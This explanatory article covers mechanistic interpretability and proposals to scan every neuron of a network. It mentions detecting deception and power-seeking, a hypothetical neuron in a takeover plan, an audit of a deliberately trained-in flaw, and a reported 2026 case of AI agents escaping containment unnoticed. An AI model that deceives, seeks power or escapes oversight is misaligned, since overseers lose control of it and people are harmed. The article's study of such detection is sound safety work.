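# Scanning a whole neural network: can reading every weight and activation tell us what it computes?

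## What is inside a neural network, and what can be read from it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic units. Programmers arrange the units, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the numbers that govern them until the network's outputs fit a very large set of examples. The chatbots ChatGPT and Claude run on such networks, as do programs that sort photographs or play Go. Anyone who has a network's file can print every number in it, but nobody can fully explain what a large network computes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks by their inner parts, have mostly studied selected pieces. A more ambitious idea is the whole-network scan, in which automated tools would read every part and another tool would combine the readings into one account.

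### From text to the next token

The standard design for large language models is the transformer (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A transformer of this kind processes text from left to right and computes how probable each possible continuation is. The sizes below are for GPT-3, the reference case in the course notes *Transformers*. GPT-3 is an OpenAI model from 2020 that newer models have long since overtaken.

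The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. GPT-3's list has 50,257 entries. For each token, the program looks up a vector, which in GPT-3 is a list of 12,288 numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The network then carries one vector for each position, up to 2,048 positions.

The vectors pass through 96 layers, each with two stages. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, the network scores that position and all earlier ones for relevance, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and combines information from those positions in those proportions. In "The keys to the cabinet", attention can carry the fact that "keys" is plural forward to the last word, where it helps make "are" more probable than "is" as the next word. The second stage, the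 MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a set of neurons that processes each position separately, with each neuron adding a contribution to the vector. Both stages add to the vector without overwriting it, so it serves as a running total, called the residual stream, and later layers can use what earlier layers added.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the list. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three candidates become roughly 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one.

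### One neuron by hand

Two sorts of number take part in all this. Weights, or parameters, are fixed once training ends, and the model's file consists of little else. Activations are the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input; they are new each time, and they vanish unless somebody saves them. (The shares in the attention stage are activations in this sense, although engineers often call them "attention weights".)

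Take a neuron with three inputs. Training has given it the weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25, one for each input, and a bias of −0.25, a constant that it always adds. Suppose that the earlier parts of the network supply the values 2, 1 and 3. The neuron computes

(0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 1) + (0.25 × 3) − 0.25 = 0.5

and then applies an activation function. The simplest common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so the neuron's activation is 0.5. If the first input drops from 2 to 0, the sum falls to −0.5 and the activation to 0. The weights have not moved. Each weight describes a connection: the −1 means that the second input pushes this neuron down, and pushes harder than the third input pushes it up, unit for unit. Neurons further on will multiply the 0.5 by weights of their own.

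Without the bend at zero, or a similar one, any stack of these layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. Recent language models mostly use smoother curves than ReLU for the same purpose. A neuron in GPT-3 has 12,288 inputs instead of three. The network applies it with the same weights at every position, so each neuron produces one activation per token.

The example also shows the most basic experiment in the field, ablation, in which researchers replace a part's activation with zero and see what changes later in the network. If the second input is set to zero and the other two stay at 2 and 3, the neuron's activation rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so on this input the second connection was lowering it by 1. Researchers often use the part's average activation over many inputs instead of zero, because the part may rarely be at zero in normal operation.

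### Exact access, and what it leaves out

Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages of studying an artificial network rather than a brain. Researchers can record every neuron at once, for millions of inputs, without noise or fatigue, and can return to the same neurons later. The network's file also contains every connection, including its strength and whether it excites or inhibits. Neuroscientists work hard to map which cells connect to which, and their maps still lack those details. Two laboratories can also study the same neuron in the same network, whereas no two brains share their cells.

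Interventions are just as easy. Olah cites work in which researchers ablated neurons in an image generator, which removed trees and windows from its pictures, and other work that left a game-playing program unable to detect one enemy without losing its other skills. One group rebuilt a large piece of a network from scratch and spliced it in. All this requires access to the weights. A customer using a commercial model over the internet sees only what the company chooses to return. "Exact" also needs a small qualification, because different hardware can round the same sum slightly differently.

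None of this amounts to understanding. A reader can check each step of the arithmetic in the neuron above and still not know whether an activation of 0.5 means a plural noun, a dog's ear or nothing with a name. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that the code that defines and trains a network fits on a few screens, and that students learn to understand it. The trained network can be inspected down to the last operation, yet Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

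Lillicrap and Kording argue that humans, so far at least, need a compact description to understand something, and that a trained network may not have one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found anything similar for Go, where a player who has mastered any small set of rules still has a lot to learn. When they wrote, no one had compressed a network that recognises everyday objects below about 100,000 free parameters, and the compressed versions were no more readable than the originals. They attribute this to the world itself, which is full of facts that no short formula generates. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and one is red in a famous song.

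Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a neural network has a middle level of description, like the temperature and pressure that sum up a gas without tracking its atoms. They point out that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, while each cell in a brain may be unique, as may neurons that training has given different weights. They do not claim to have proved the task impossible, and they offer a useful test of success, which is whether a person could write a working network directly in the language of description, without training. Better recording alone will probably not produce such a language. Ba (2025) notes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that a decade of major advances in recording brain activity has still not produced a theory that links computation to intelligent behaviour.

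### Features, and neurons with several jobs

By 2020, researchers had passed something like that test on a very small scale. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. When they rotated a picture, one such neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started. They worked out from the weights how the network assembles a curve from shorter pieces, then set weights by hand to do the same thing. The handmade neurons behaved much like the originals.

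A feature is a property of the input, or of the network's own processing, that the network represents internally, such as a curve at a given angle. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would include "cat plus car" and so seems wrong. The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a network might discover before people do, for example about protein chemistry. They lean towards the third, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they admit that this is slightly circular.

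In the usual picture, a feature corresponds to a direction. Two neurons with activations 3 and 4 define a point on a plane. If a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), its strength at that point is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. When several features are present, their vectors add up. A feature's direction may coincide with a single neuron. One reason to expect this often is that the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which sets the neurons' axes apart from all other directions. The residual stream has no such special axes, because one could rotate every vector in it and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the network's behavior.

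Many neurons do not correspond to a single feature, though. The standard example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these share some subtle visual property, Olah and colleagues generated images from scratch to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Language models have them too. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make it very difficult to read a network part by part, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

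### Five features in two dimensions

Olah and colleagues proposed that training produces such neurons because sharing neurons between features saves space. They noticed that one layer of InceptionV1 contains a clean car detector, and that the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can usually tell which of the two activated a shared neuron. According to the superposition hypothesis, which generalises this idea, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

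Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, using an example small enough to draw. The network takes five features of differing importance, compresses them into two numbers, and then tries to recover all five. Its output is x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x holds the five features, the columns of W are the directions that store them, and b holds the biases. When all the features are present most of the time, the trained network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, in directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

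For simplicity, the pentagon's directions here have length one and the bias is −0.31. To read a feature back, the network multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the two products and the bias, and applies ReLU.

| Feature | Direction | Raw reading, only feature 1 present | After bias and ReLU | Raw reading, features 1 and 3 present | After bias and ReLU |
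|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is present, its neighbours 2 and 5 each get a false reading of 0.31, which the bias removes. Feature 1 itself drops to 0.69, which longer vectors would correct. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the scheme fails: neither is detected, and feature 2, which is absent, is. If all five are present at full strength, the arrows cancel and both stored numbers are zero. How well the scheme works therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each is absent 90% of the time, independently of the rest, two or more occur together in about 8% of inputs. If each is absent 80% of the time, the figure is 26%. If the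 two dimensions were neurons, the first would be positive for features 1, 2 and 5, however unrelated those were, and an observer would call it polysemantic.

In a space of *n* dimensions, at most *n* directions can all be at exact right angles to one another, but the number that can be at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues also found that a small network can do simple computation on overlapping features, such as taking absolute values. They suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger and sparser ones, but say it is very unclear what carries over from toy models to real networks.

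Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, but there are others. A network with no more features than neurons could still store the features along directions that don't align with individual neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several features. A suitable rotation would then separate the features completely, which is impossible when five features share a plane. Alternatively, a neuron that seems to represent three features may represent a single one that the observer has no concept for.

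What a scan has to read depends on which explanation is right. Under superposition, individual neurons mix several features, so the features have to be found another way, for instance with sparse autoencoders. These are second networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. The case for looking beyond neurons has weakened recently. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons of language models give as sparse a description as such dictionaries do. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, Olah's co-author on *Zoom In* and now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an essay that superposition was not the cause of polysemantic neurons in the early networks at all. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) quotes the essay at length.

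## The proposal to scan everything, stated as an argument

If Cammarata is right, a scan can read a network's neurons as they stand. If he is wrong, it has to read features that a second network has extracted. The plan for a whole-network scan looks much the same either way. Very many automated readers work in parallel, each on one small part. A reader collects the inputs that activate its part most strongly, looks at the weights leading in and out, perhaps ablates the part to see what changes, and writes a short statement of the part's job. A higher-level program then combines the statements into one account that people can search. Someone who wanted to know why the network refuses certain requests could look up the parts involved, read what each does and follow the connections between them. (People sometimes call such readers "probes", but researchers mostly keep that word for small classifiers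 trained to detect one chosen property.)

The plan depends on automation because so few people could do the reading. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) guesses that the world has fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, has 307,200 neurons, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). Split among 150 people, that is 2,048 neurons each, for a model that is tiny by current standards. Goodfire proposes that language models do the tedious work of sorting and labelling parts, so that these automated readers improve along with the networks they read. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, the company's chief technology officer, forecasts a suite of instruments, with different ones for the residual stream, the MLP neurons and attention.

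### A network that watches another network

The forum post *Thoughts on self-inspecting neural networks*, online by June 2024, is an early though not influential example of the idea. Its author had seen an interview with researchers who traced a concept in GPT-3 to particular weights, and wanted to do the same for everything in a network at once.

The author proposes to record the target network as a kind of image, with a pixel for each weight. (In the comments, the author calls the image a metaphor for a large array of numbers, chosen because image software is good at compressing such arrays.) Since the full record would be huge, later states would be stored only as differences from a baseline, as programmers track changes to code. A second, supervisory network would monitor the target during training. For each example, it would receive the input, the activations of the parts that respond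 appreciably, the output, a score for that output and the resulting weight changes. Its task would be to predict which weights the next example will change.

The author expects that once it could do that, developers could use it to update only the weights that need updating, which would make training cheaper. They could also connect it to a language model and ask in ordinary words where the network stores a given concept, which parts handle a given prompt, and what else will change if the network learns something new. The author's most ambitious request is for a database of all the knowledge and rules in the network. Outsiders could search it for hidden goals, and anyone could test it by using it to predict the network's output for a new input.

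A commenter liked the general aim and asked what the supervisory network would learn from. The author replied that the training data would be the target's inputs, outputs and weight changes, and that labels in human language should be possible because the inputs and outputs are human text. The commenter also asked whether the scheme would do more to make AI safe than to make it powerful. The author conceded that it might speed up both and thought that safety researchers would have to accept this.

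That reply covers only half of the task. We can check a prediction about which weights will change by training the network, but we have no known correct answer for checking the claim that a group of weights stores the concept of justice. The weights that change when a network learns a fact may not be the ones that store it, since training can alter how the network retrieves a fact as well as where it stores it.

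### The comparison with a medical scan

Supporters now often compare the goal to a brain scan. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a checkup that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users bypass its safeguards. He imagines developers scanning a model, retraining it and scanning it again, much as a doctor orders MRIs before and after prescribing a drug to see whether it is working.

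Amodei writes that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would also bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

Amodei was optimistic because of recent results at Anthropic. Researchers there had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and had used an AI system to label them. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them. The researchers had also traced a small number of circuits by hand, though he expects there are millions. Separately, one group deliberately trained a flaw into a model and challenged several other teams to find it. Multiple teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei admits that even with a complete list of concepts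 and circuits, researchers would still have to work out how to use it to reduce risk.

Researchers understand neural networks less well than the medical comparison implies. A radiologist can interpret a rather blurred picture of an organ because anatomists have studied it for centuries and the radiologist knows what a healthy one looks like. A neural network can be measured exactly, but there is no atlas of healthy networks to compare it with, so the measurements would be of little use until somebody had worked out what they mean.

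The 2027 goal is still a year away. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an October 2026 essay, imagines a near-perfect brain scan running constantly while a model is in use, but its author considers the field very far from solving interpretability. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that groups of AI agents built by leading firms escaped containment over the summer of 2026 and disrupted the public internet, often without the firms' knowledge. This was a general failure of oversight and did not test any scanning method, but a working checkup ought to help catch such problems.

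The largest development since Amodei wrote is Cammarata's October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). It reports preliminary audits of a large open model in which roughly 90% of neuron poles (each neuron's positive and negative directions, counted separately) had one main job. In November, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

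Others think that the field has barely started. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor*. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right. A neuron can have a recognisable theme while nobody knows what the network does with it, so the share of neurons with a main job could be high even if the share of the workings that anyone understands is very low. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a sceptical reply to Amodei's forecast, describes an intensifying debate among experts about whether the work is worth doing.

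### Why the whole might be easier than a part

Cammarata suggests that it may be harder to understand a network by starting with the part that matters most, such as whatever makes it deceive people, and leaving the rest for later. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata compares a network to a jigsaw or a crossword, where each part solved narrows the possibilities for the rest.

In one of Amodei's examples, a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Suppose that researchers have identified "Dallas" and "Austin" but not the feature between them. The texts that activate it mention Houston, oil wells and rodeos, so it could represent Texas, the oil industry or cowboys. Its strong connections to "Dallas" and "Austin" make Texas more likely, because neither oil nor cowboys would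 single out Austin as an answer. A researcher who studied this feature alone would have the texts but not the labels of the features connected to it. Once labelled, "Texas" helps researchers identify the next unknown feature that connects to it.

Cammarata has two more reasons for reading everything. The first is that "deception" is a human category, useful for a first look, but the mechanisms that contribute to deceptive behaviour may be much finer and may have no names to search for in advance. The second is that larger networks, though they take longer to read, seem to learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, so each step may be simpler.

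How much the crossings help depends on the network. A crossword has one correct word for each entry, and a crossing letter is either right or wrong. In a transformer, a neuron can receive signals from every neuron in the earlier layers through the residual stream, so knowing what one neighbour does may barely narrow down the neuron's own role unless a few connections dominate. Arora and colleagues found that circuits are sparse in terms of neurons, which is encouraging because it suggests that relatively few neurons matter for any one task. The argument also requires each neuron to have one main job. A weight between two polysemantic neurons could represent so many relations that it rules out almost nothing.

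Mistakes spread the same way as correct answers. A wrong word in a crossword gives wrong letters to every word that crosses it, and a set of labels could likewise agree with one another and still be false. Experiments on the network can catch this, because a wrong label should eventually lead to a wrong prediction about what an ablation will do. The last step of Cammarata's argument is that reading a network's own parts might be most of what interpretability needs, which he calls highly speculative.

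### Five premises

Supporters seldom set the proposal out step by step. For a scan to produce a full account of a network, five things have to be true:

1. Researchers can read every weight and every activation.
2. The network divides into parts, each with a job that somebody can state.
3. Automated readers can state those jobs correctly at the scale of the whole network.
4. A tool can combine the statements into an account of what the network computes.
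5. Whatever the account leaves out is small and harmless.

Only a guarantee that a network contains nothing dangerous needs all five in a strict form. A checkup that finds most problems, like Amodei's, can be useful without finding all of them, and a searchable database could help scientists even if it had large gaps.

**Access.** Supporters are most confident about this premise. Goodfire writes of complete access to weights, activations and attention patterns. A network produces activations only when someone runs it on an input, so the premise must mean that anyone with the network's file can run any input they choose and read any activation. The supervisory network in the forum post would also need the weight changes from training, which the developer would have to save during training because the finished file doesn't contain them.

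An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles by Anthropic researchers and others, compares a neural network to a compiled computer program, one already translated into machine instructions. The weights correspond to the program file, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory during the run. A neuron or a feature direction corresponds to a variable, a place in memory that holds one quantity. Engineers who reverse-engineer a program have to work out what its variables stand for, and anyone scanning a network would have to do the same for its neurons or features.

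Programs have variables because programmers put them there. For the premise to hold, training must have produced something equivalent, with boundaries a reader can find. Each part's job must also have a description short enough to write down, and the job must stay the same across inputs or change only in ways the description covers. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that trained networks have any such level of description. Even researchers who expect to find one have not agreed on the unit. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) set out to explain how training selects between circuits and came to see defining a circuit as the real difficulty. As one possible approach, the essay suggests looking for components that training selects together.

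**Correct readings at scale.** This premise requires readings to be more than plausible labels. The label "responds to legal language" might fit the twenty texts that activate a neuron most strongly and fail on the next thousand. A correct reading should predict when the part will activate on new inputs and how changing it would affect later parts of the network. Nearly every part should have such a reading. Readers that were right 99% of the time would still mislabel about 3,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. If those errors were scattered at random, neighbouring readings might expose many of them. But if every reader were a copy of the same language model, they would probably all get the same kinds of part wrong. The premise also requires that single readings don't become much harder as networks grow, so that a larger network needs more readers but not more capable ones.

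**Combination.** A complete list of each part's job doesn't yet explain what the network computes, because the output depends on how the parts act together. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, gave the Hindustan Times the deliberately odd example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects but might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Both labels would be accurate but wouldn't reveal the plan. The tool therefore has to describe what each part does given the state of the others. If it uses several kinds of reader, as Balsam expects, it also has to translate between their units.

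Errors build up over the steps of an explanation. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, independently of the rest, the whole chain is right only about 60% of the time. The test suggested in the forum post would suit this premise well. Someone is given the account without the network and tries to predict what the network will do.

The unexplained remainder of a network could be small and still be harmful. A mechanism that responds only to one rare phrase would take up almost none of the network's activity, but could do great damage when the phrase appeared. Calling the remainder small also requires saying what it is a share of, since the figure could be very different for neurons, total activation and behaviour.

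To call the remainder harmless, researchers would need evidence about parts they don't understand. They could ablate all the unexplained parts together and check whether the network behaves differently, but this test would cover only the inputs they tried. To support the premise, they would need either a method that works without knowing in advance which inputs would reveal harm, or a good reason to think that training never puts anything harmful in the parts they find hardest to describe.

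## What would count as complete knowledge of a network

The five premises state what a scan needs to succeed, but they don't define success. "Complete knowledge" of a network could mean a copy of all its numbers, a label for every part, the ability to predict its output for any input, a shorter description of the same computation, or a guarantee about its behavior on all inputs. Someone can have any one of these without having the next.

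Anyone who downloads an open model gets its weights, but no labels for what its neurons detect. Even with those labels, we might not be able to predict what the network will do. Suppose two small networks each have one neuron that detects plural subjects and another that detects questions. One network outputs the plural activation minus the question activation, and the other outputs the reverse. The neurons have the same labels in both networks, but whenever one output is positive, the other is negative.

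Anyone who can run a network can predict its output for a text by submitting the text and reading the result. Even a customer with no access to the weights can do this, and learns nothing about how the network works. A correct prediction is therefore evidence of understanding only if it comes from an explanation of the network rather than from running it.

A short description of a network may not guarantee its output on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes 151 small transformers trained to report the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. "It reports the largest number" is much shorter than a list of weights. But the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average, so a typical one fails on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million possible inputs, and the description does not identify which ones.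 Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs would give a guarantee without any description, so these kinds of knowledge are not levels that each include the one before.

### A worm and a microprocessor

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, nobody can predict the worm's behavior from the map alone. The map leaves out most of what each cell does with the signals it receives, so it is a little unfair to cite the worm as a warning about neural networks, as people sometimes do.

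A microprocessor is a better comparison because no data about it is missing. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections of all 3,510 transistors, accurately enough to run old video games in simulation. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, then applied standard neuroscience methods to see whether they would reveal how the chip worked.

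They began by disabling transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study damaged brains and AI researchers ablate neurons. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Some of the others stopped only one game, because that game needed a circuit that the other two did not. These transistors are not specific to a game, as a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be, but form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use.

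Next, Jonas and Kording looked for what made each transistor switch on. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the researchers knew from the chip's design that the five they plotted had no direct role in setting that brightness. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions of the chip got some connections right and missed others. Another method, which summarised the activity of all the transistors as six signals, recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording did not think this told them much about how the chip processes information.

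Electrical engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from its registers to an arithmetic unit made of adders, which are made of logic gates. So a good middle-level description existed, and the methods failed to find it. Lillicrap and Kording later raised a different problem when they doubted that a trained network has such a description at all.

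An automated reader that collects the inputs that activate part of a network and then ablates that part is doing much the same as Jonas and Kording did, so their result is directly relevant to whole-network scans. Such a reader could label every transistor on the chip, and its labels would match what it observed but be wrong about what the transistors are for. But the study was a hard test because Jonas and Kording recorded the chip only while it was starting up games, which uses many of its functions at once. They accept that they might have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation. AI researchers can choose inputs that isolate one behaviour. They can also study what a network's connections compute, whereas the analysis of the chip's wiring only sorted transistors into types.

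### A network that computes a fingerprint

The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle in which a solver found the program inside a neural network but still could not say what input would produce a nonzero output. The firm released the network with its weights and asked people to work out what it did. The network takes a piece of text and outputs 0 for almost everything, including the sample input "vegetable dog". Its designers had set the weights by hand, and a student named Alex, whose solution the firm describes, saw immediately that they were all whole numbers.

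Alex started from the end. The last layers compare 16 numbers that the network has computed with 16 fixed numbers stored in its biases. If *v* is a computed number and *x* the stored number it should match, the network calculates

ReLU(*v* − *x* − 1) − 2 × ReLU(*v* − *x*) + ReLU(*v* − *x* + 1).

When *v* equals *x*, this is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. When *v* is too large by 3, it is 2 − 6 + 4 = 0, and the terms cancel in the same way for any other excess. When *v* is too small, all three terms are 0. The network adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is positive only if every number matches.

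The rest was much harder. Alex converted the network into a system of equations and merged neurons that only passed a value along, which cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. The software still could not find an input that produced a match. Alex then reasoned that a puzzle designer would want a function that nobody could reverse, and noticed that the pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times. This suggested a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint and is designed to be very hard to reverse. Alex fed in some texts and compared the activations near the end of the network with the fingerprints from several common hash functions. The activations matched the MD5 fingerprints.

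The whole network therefore has a two-line description: compute the MD5 fingerprint of the text, and output 1 if it equals the stored fingerprint. Alex could read the stored fingerprint in the biases but did not know which text produces it. There are 2¹²⁸ possible fingerprints, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so trying random texts was hopeless. The designers had left hints that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried all 100 million pairs from a list of the 10,000 most popular words without success, but a longer list contained the answer.

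The description also turned out to be slightly wrong, because the network does not compute MD5 correctly for texts of more than 32 characters. It should store the text's length in bits as a series of bytes, each holding a number from 0 to 255. A length of 384 should become 128, 1, 0, 0 (that is, 128 + 1 × 256), but the network stores 384, 0, 0, 0. Alex spent two days tracing the fault, hoping to exploit it, and then learned that the designers had introduced it by accident. Even they could not have given a correct guarantee about the network's behavior on all inputs.

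The designers of this network made it difficult on purpose, and ordinary training may never produce one like it. But it proves that we can have an exact account of what a network computes without knowing what will trigger it, which is the question that matters most in practice.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Alex could check the MD5 description against an existing program. A trained language model has no such program, so researchers need other ways to tell whether an explanation is right, and they have to decide what it should match. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes between explanations that produce the same outputs as the network and explanations whose intermediate steps also match its activations, layer by layer. For example, sorting four numbers and comparing them in pairs both find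 the largest, but at most one of these methods describes how a particular network does it. The paper also points out that compressing a file does not obviously make it easier to understand, so it is not enough for an explanation to be short. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical theory of the same goal, which it describes as finding intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify a network's known but opaque details.

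The usual test of an explanation is to ablate everything it leaves out and see whether the behaviour survives. The result depends on what replaces the missing activations. If a part's activation is always either +1 or −1, equally often, its average is 0, a value that the rest of the network has never received. Replacing the activation with that average might therefore cause damage even if the explanation is right. It also matters which inputs go into the average. In recent work on sparse circuits, described in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI used averages over the full range of training text. This is stricter than averaging over examples of one task, because those averages already contain information about the task.

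*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, avoids artificial values by replacing each activation with the same part's activation on another real input. The explanation being tested determines which swaps are allowed. For example, a network might read three numbers and report whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The proposed explanation might be that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines their results, and part C and the third number are irrelevant. If this is right, then when the network runs on 5, 6, 7, A's activation can be replaced with its activation on 8, 0, 4, because the first number is greater than 3 in both cases. C's activation can be replaced with its activation on any input.

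The procedure works backwards from the output and makes all the permitted swaps at once, including swaps among the inputs to each part. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before. The score is 100% if the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) stays the same, and 0% if the loss is as high as with randomly shuffled answers.

Redwood first tested a small transformer that judges whether the brackets in a sequence balance. Its researchers had traced the model's answer to three attention heads, which are separate units within the attention stages. They explained that two heads check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while the third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. The explanation scored 88% when they added details of how the first two heads work, 84% with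 details of the third head instead, and 72% with both. More detailed explanations scored lower because they led to more swaps in the test, which exposed more errors.

They also studied induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. The simple account of how a two-layer model does this scored only 35%. They raised the score to 86% by allowing for comparisons of three tokens in a row and for several extra routes through the network.

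A high score does not prove that an explanation is correct. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which of them a part detects. It can also overrate an explanation that leaves out parts working against the behaviour, since scrambling those parts may improve performance and hide other mistakes. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later commented under the Redwood Research post that the method was still the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation explains. He thought its main contribution was negative, because it had shown how poor the explanations were and helped persuade the group to give up interpretability research. In his view, nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything larger than a toy network. Another researcher replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up well under the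 same kind of test.

Gao is much more hopeful about the field but gives a similar account of the scores. He writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of, so researchers use weaker ones to track progress.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation on a sample of inputs. Gross and colleagues wanted a result that covers all of them. They look for a number *b* such that

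average score over all inputs ≥ *b*,

where the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proof has two parts. One is a program that takes the network's weights and calculates *b*. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the program never returns a number higher than the true average. They measure the length of a proof by how much arithmetic the program does, and its quality by how close *b* comes to the true accuracy.

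A proof that guarantees only 0% accuracy takes no work. A proof that runs the network on every input gives the exact accuracy, but takes so much computation that it was feasible only for sequences of up to four numbers. An explanation helps with proofs between these extremes because it lets the program skip cases. The program has to assume the worst about anything the explanation doesn't cover, which is something like an ablation that gives the unexplained parts whatever values would lower the network's accuracy most.

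The networks in the study have one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer, and copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. For the sequence 50, 3, 49, 7, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 50, 23% to 49 and almost none to the rest, so 50 gets the highest score.

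Using only part of this explanation, they proved that they need to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, taking the worst order each time. They call this the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. Shorter proofs also use the fact that attention rises steadily with the size of a number, so the program can treat all sufficiently small numbers together.

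| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Approximate number of operations | Approximate number of values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Shorter than cubic | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| The same, without one refinement | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |

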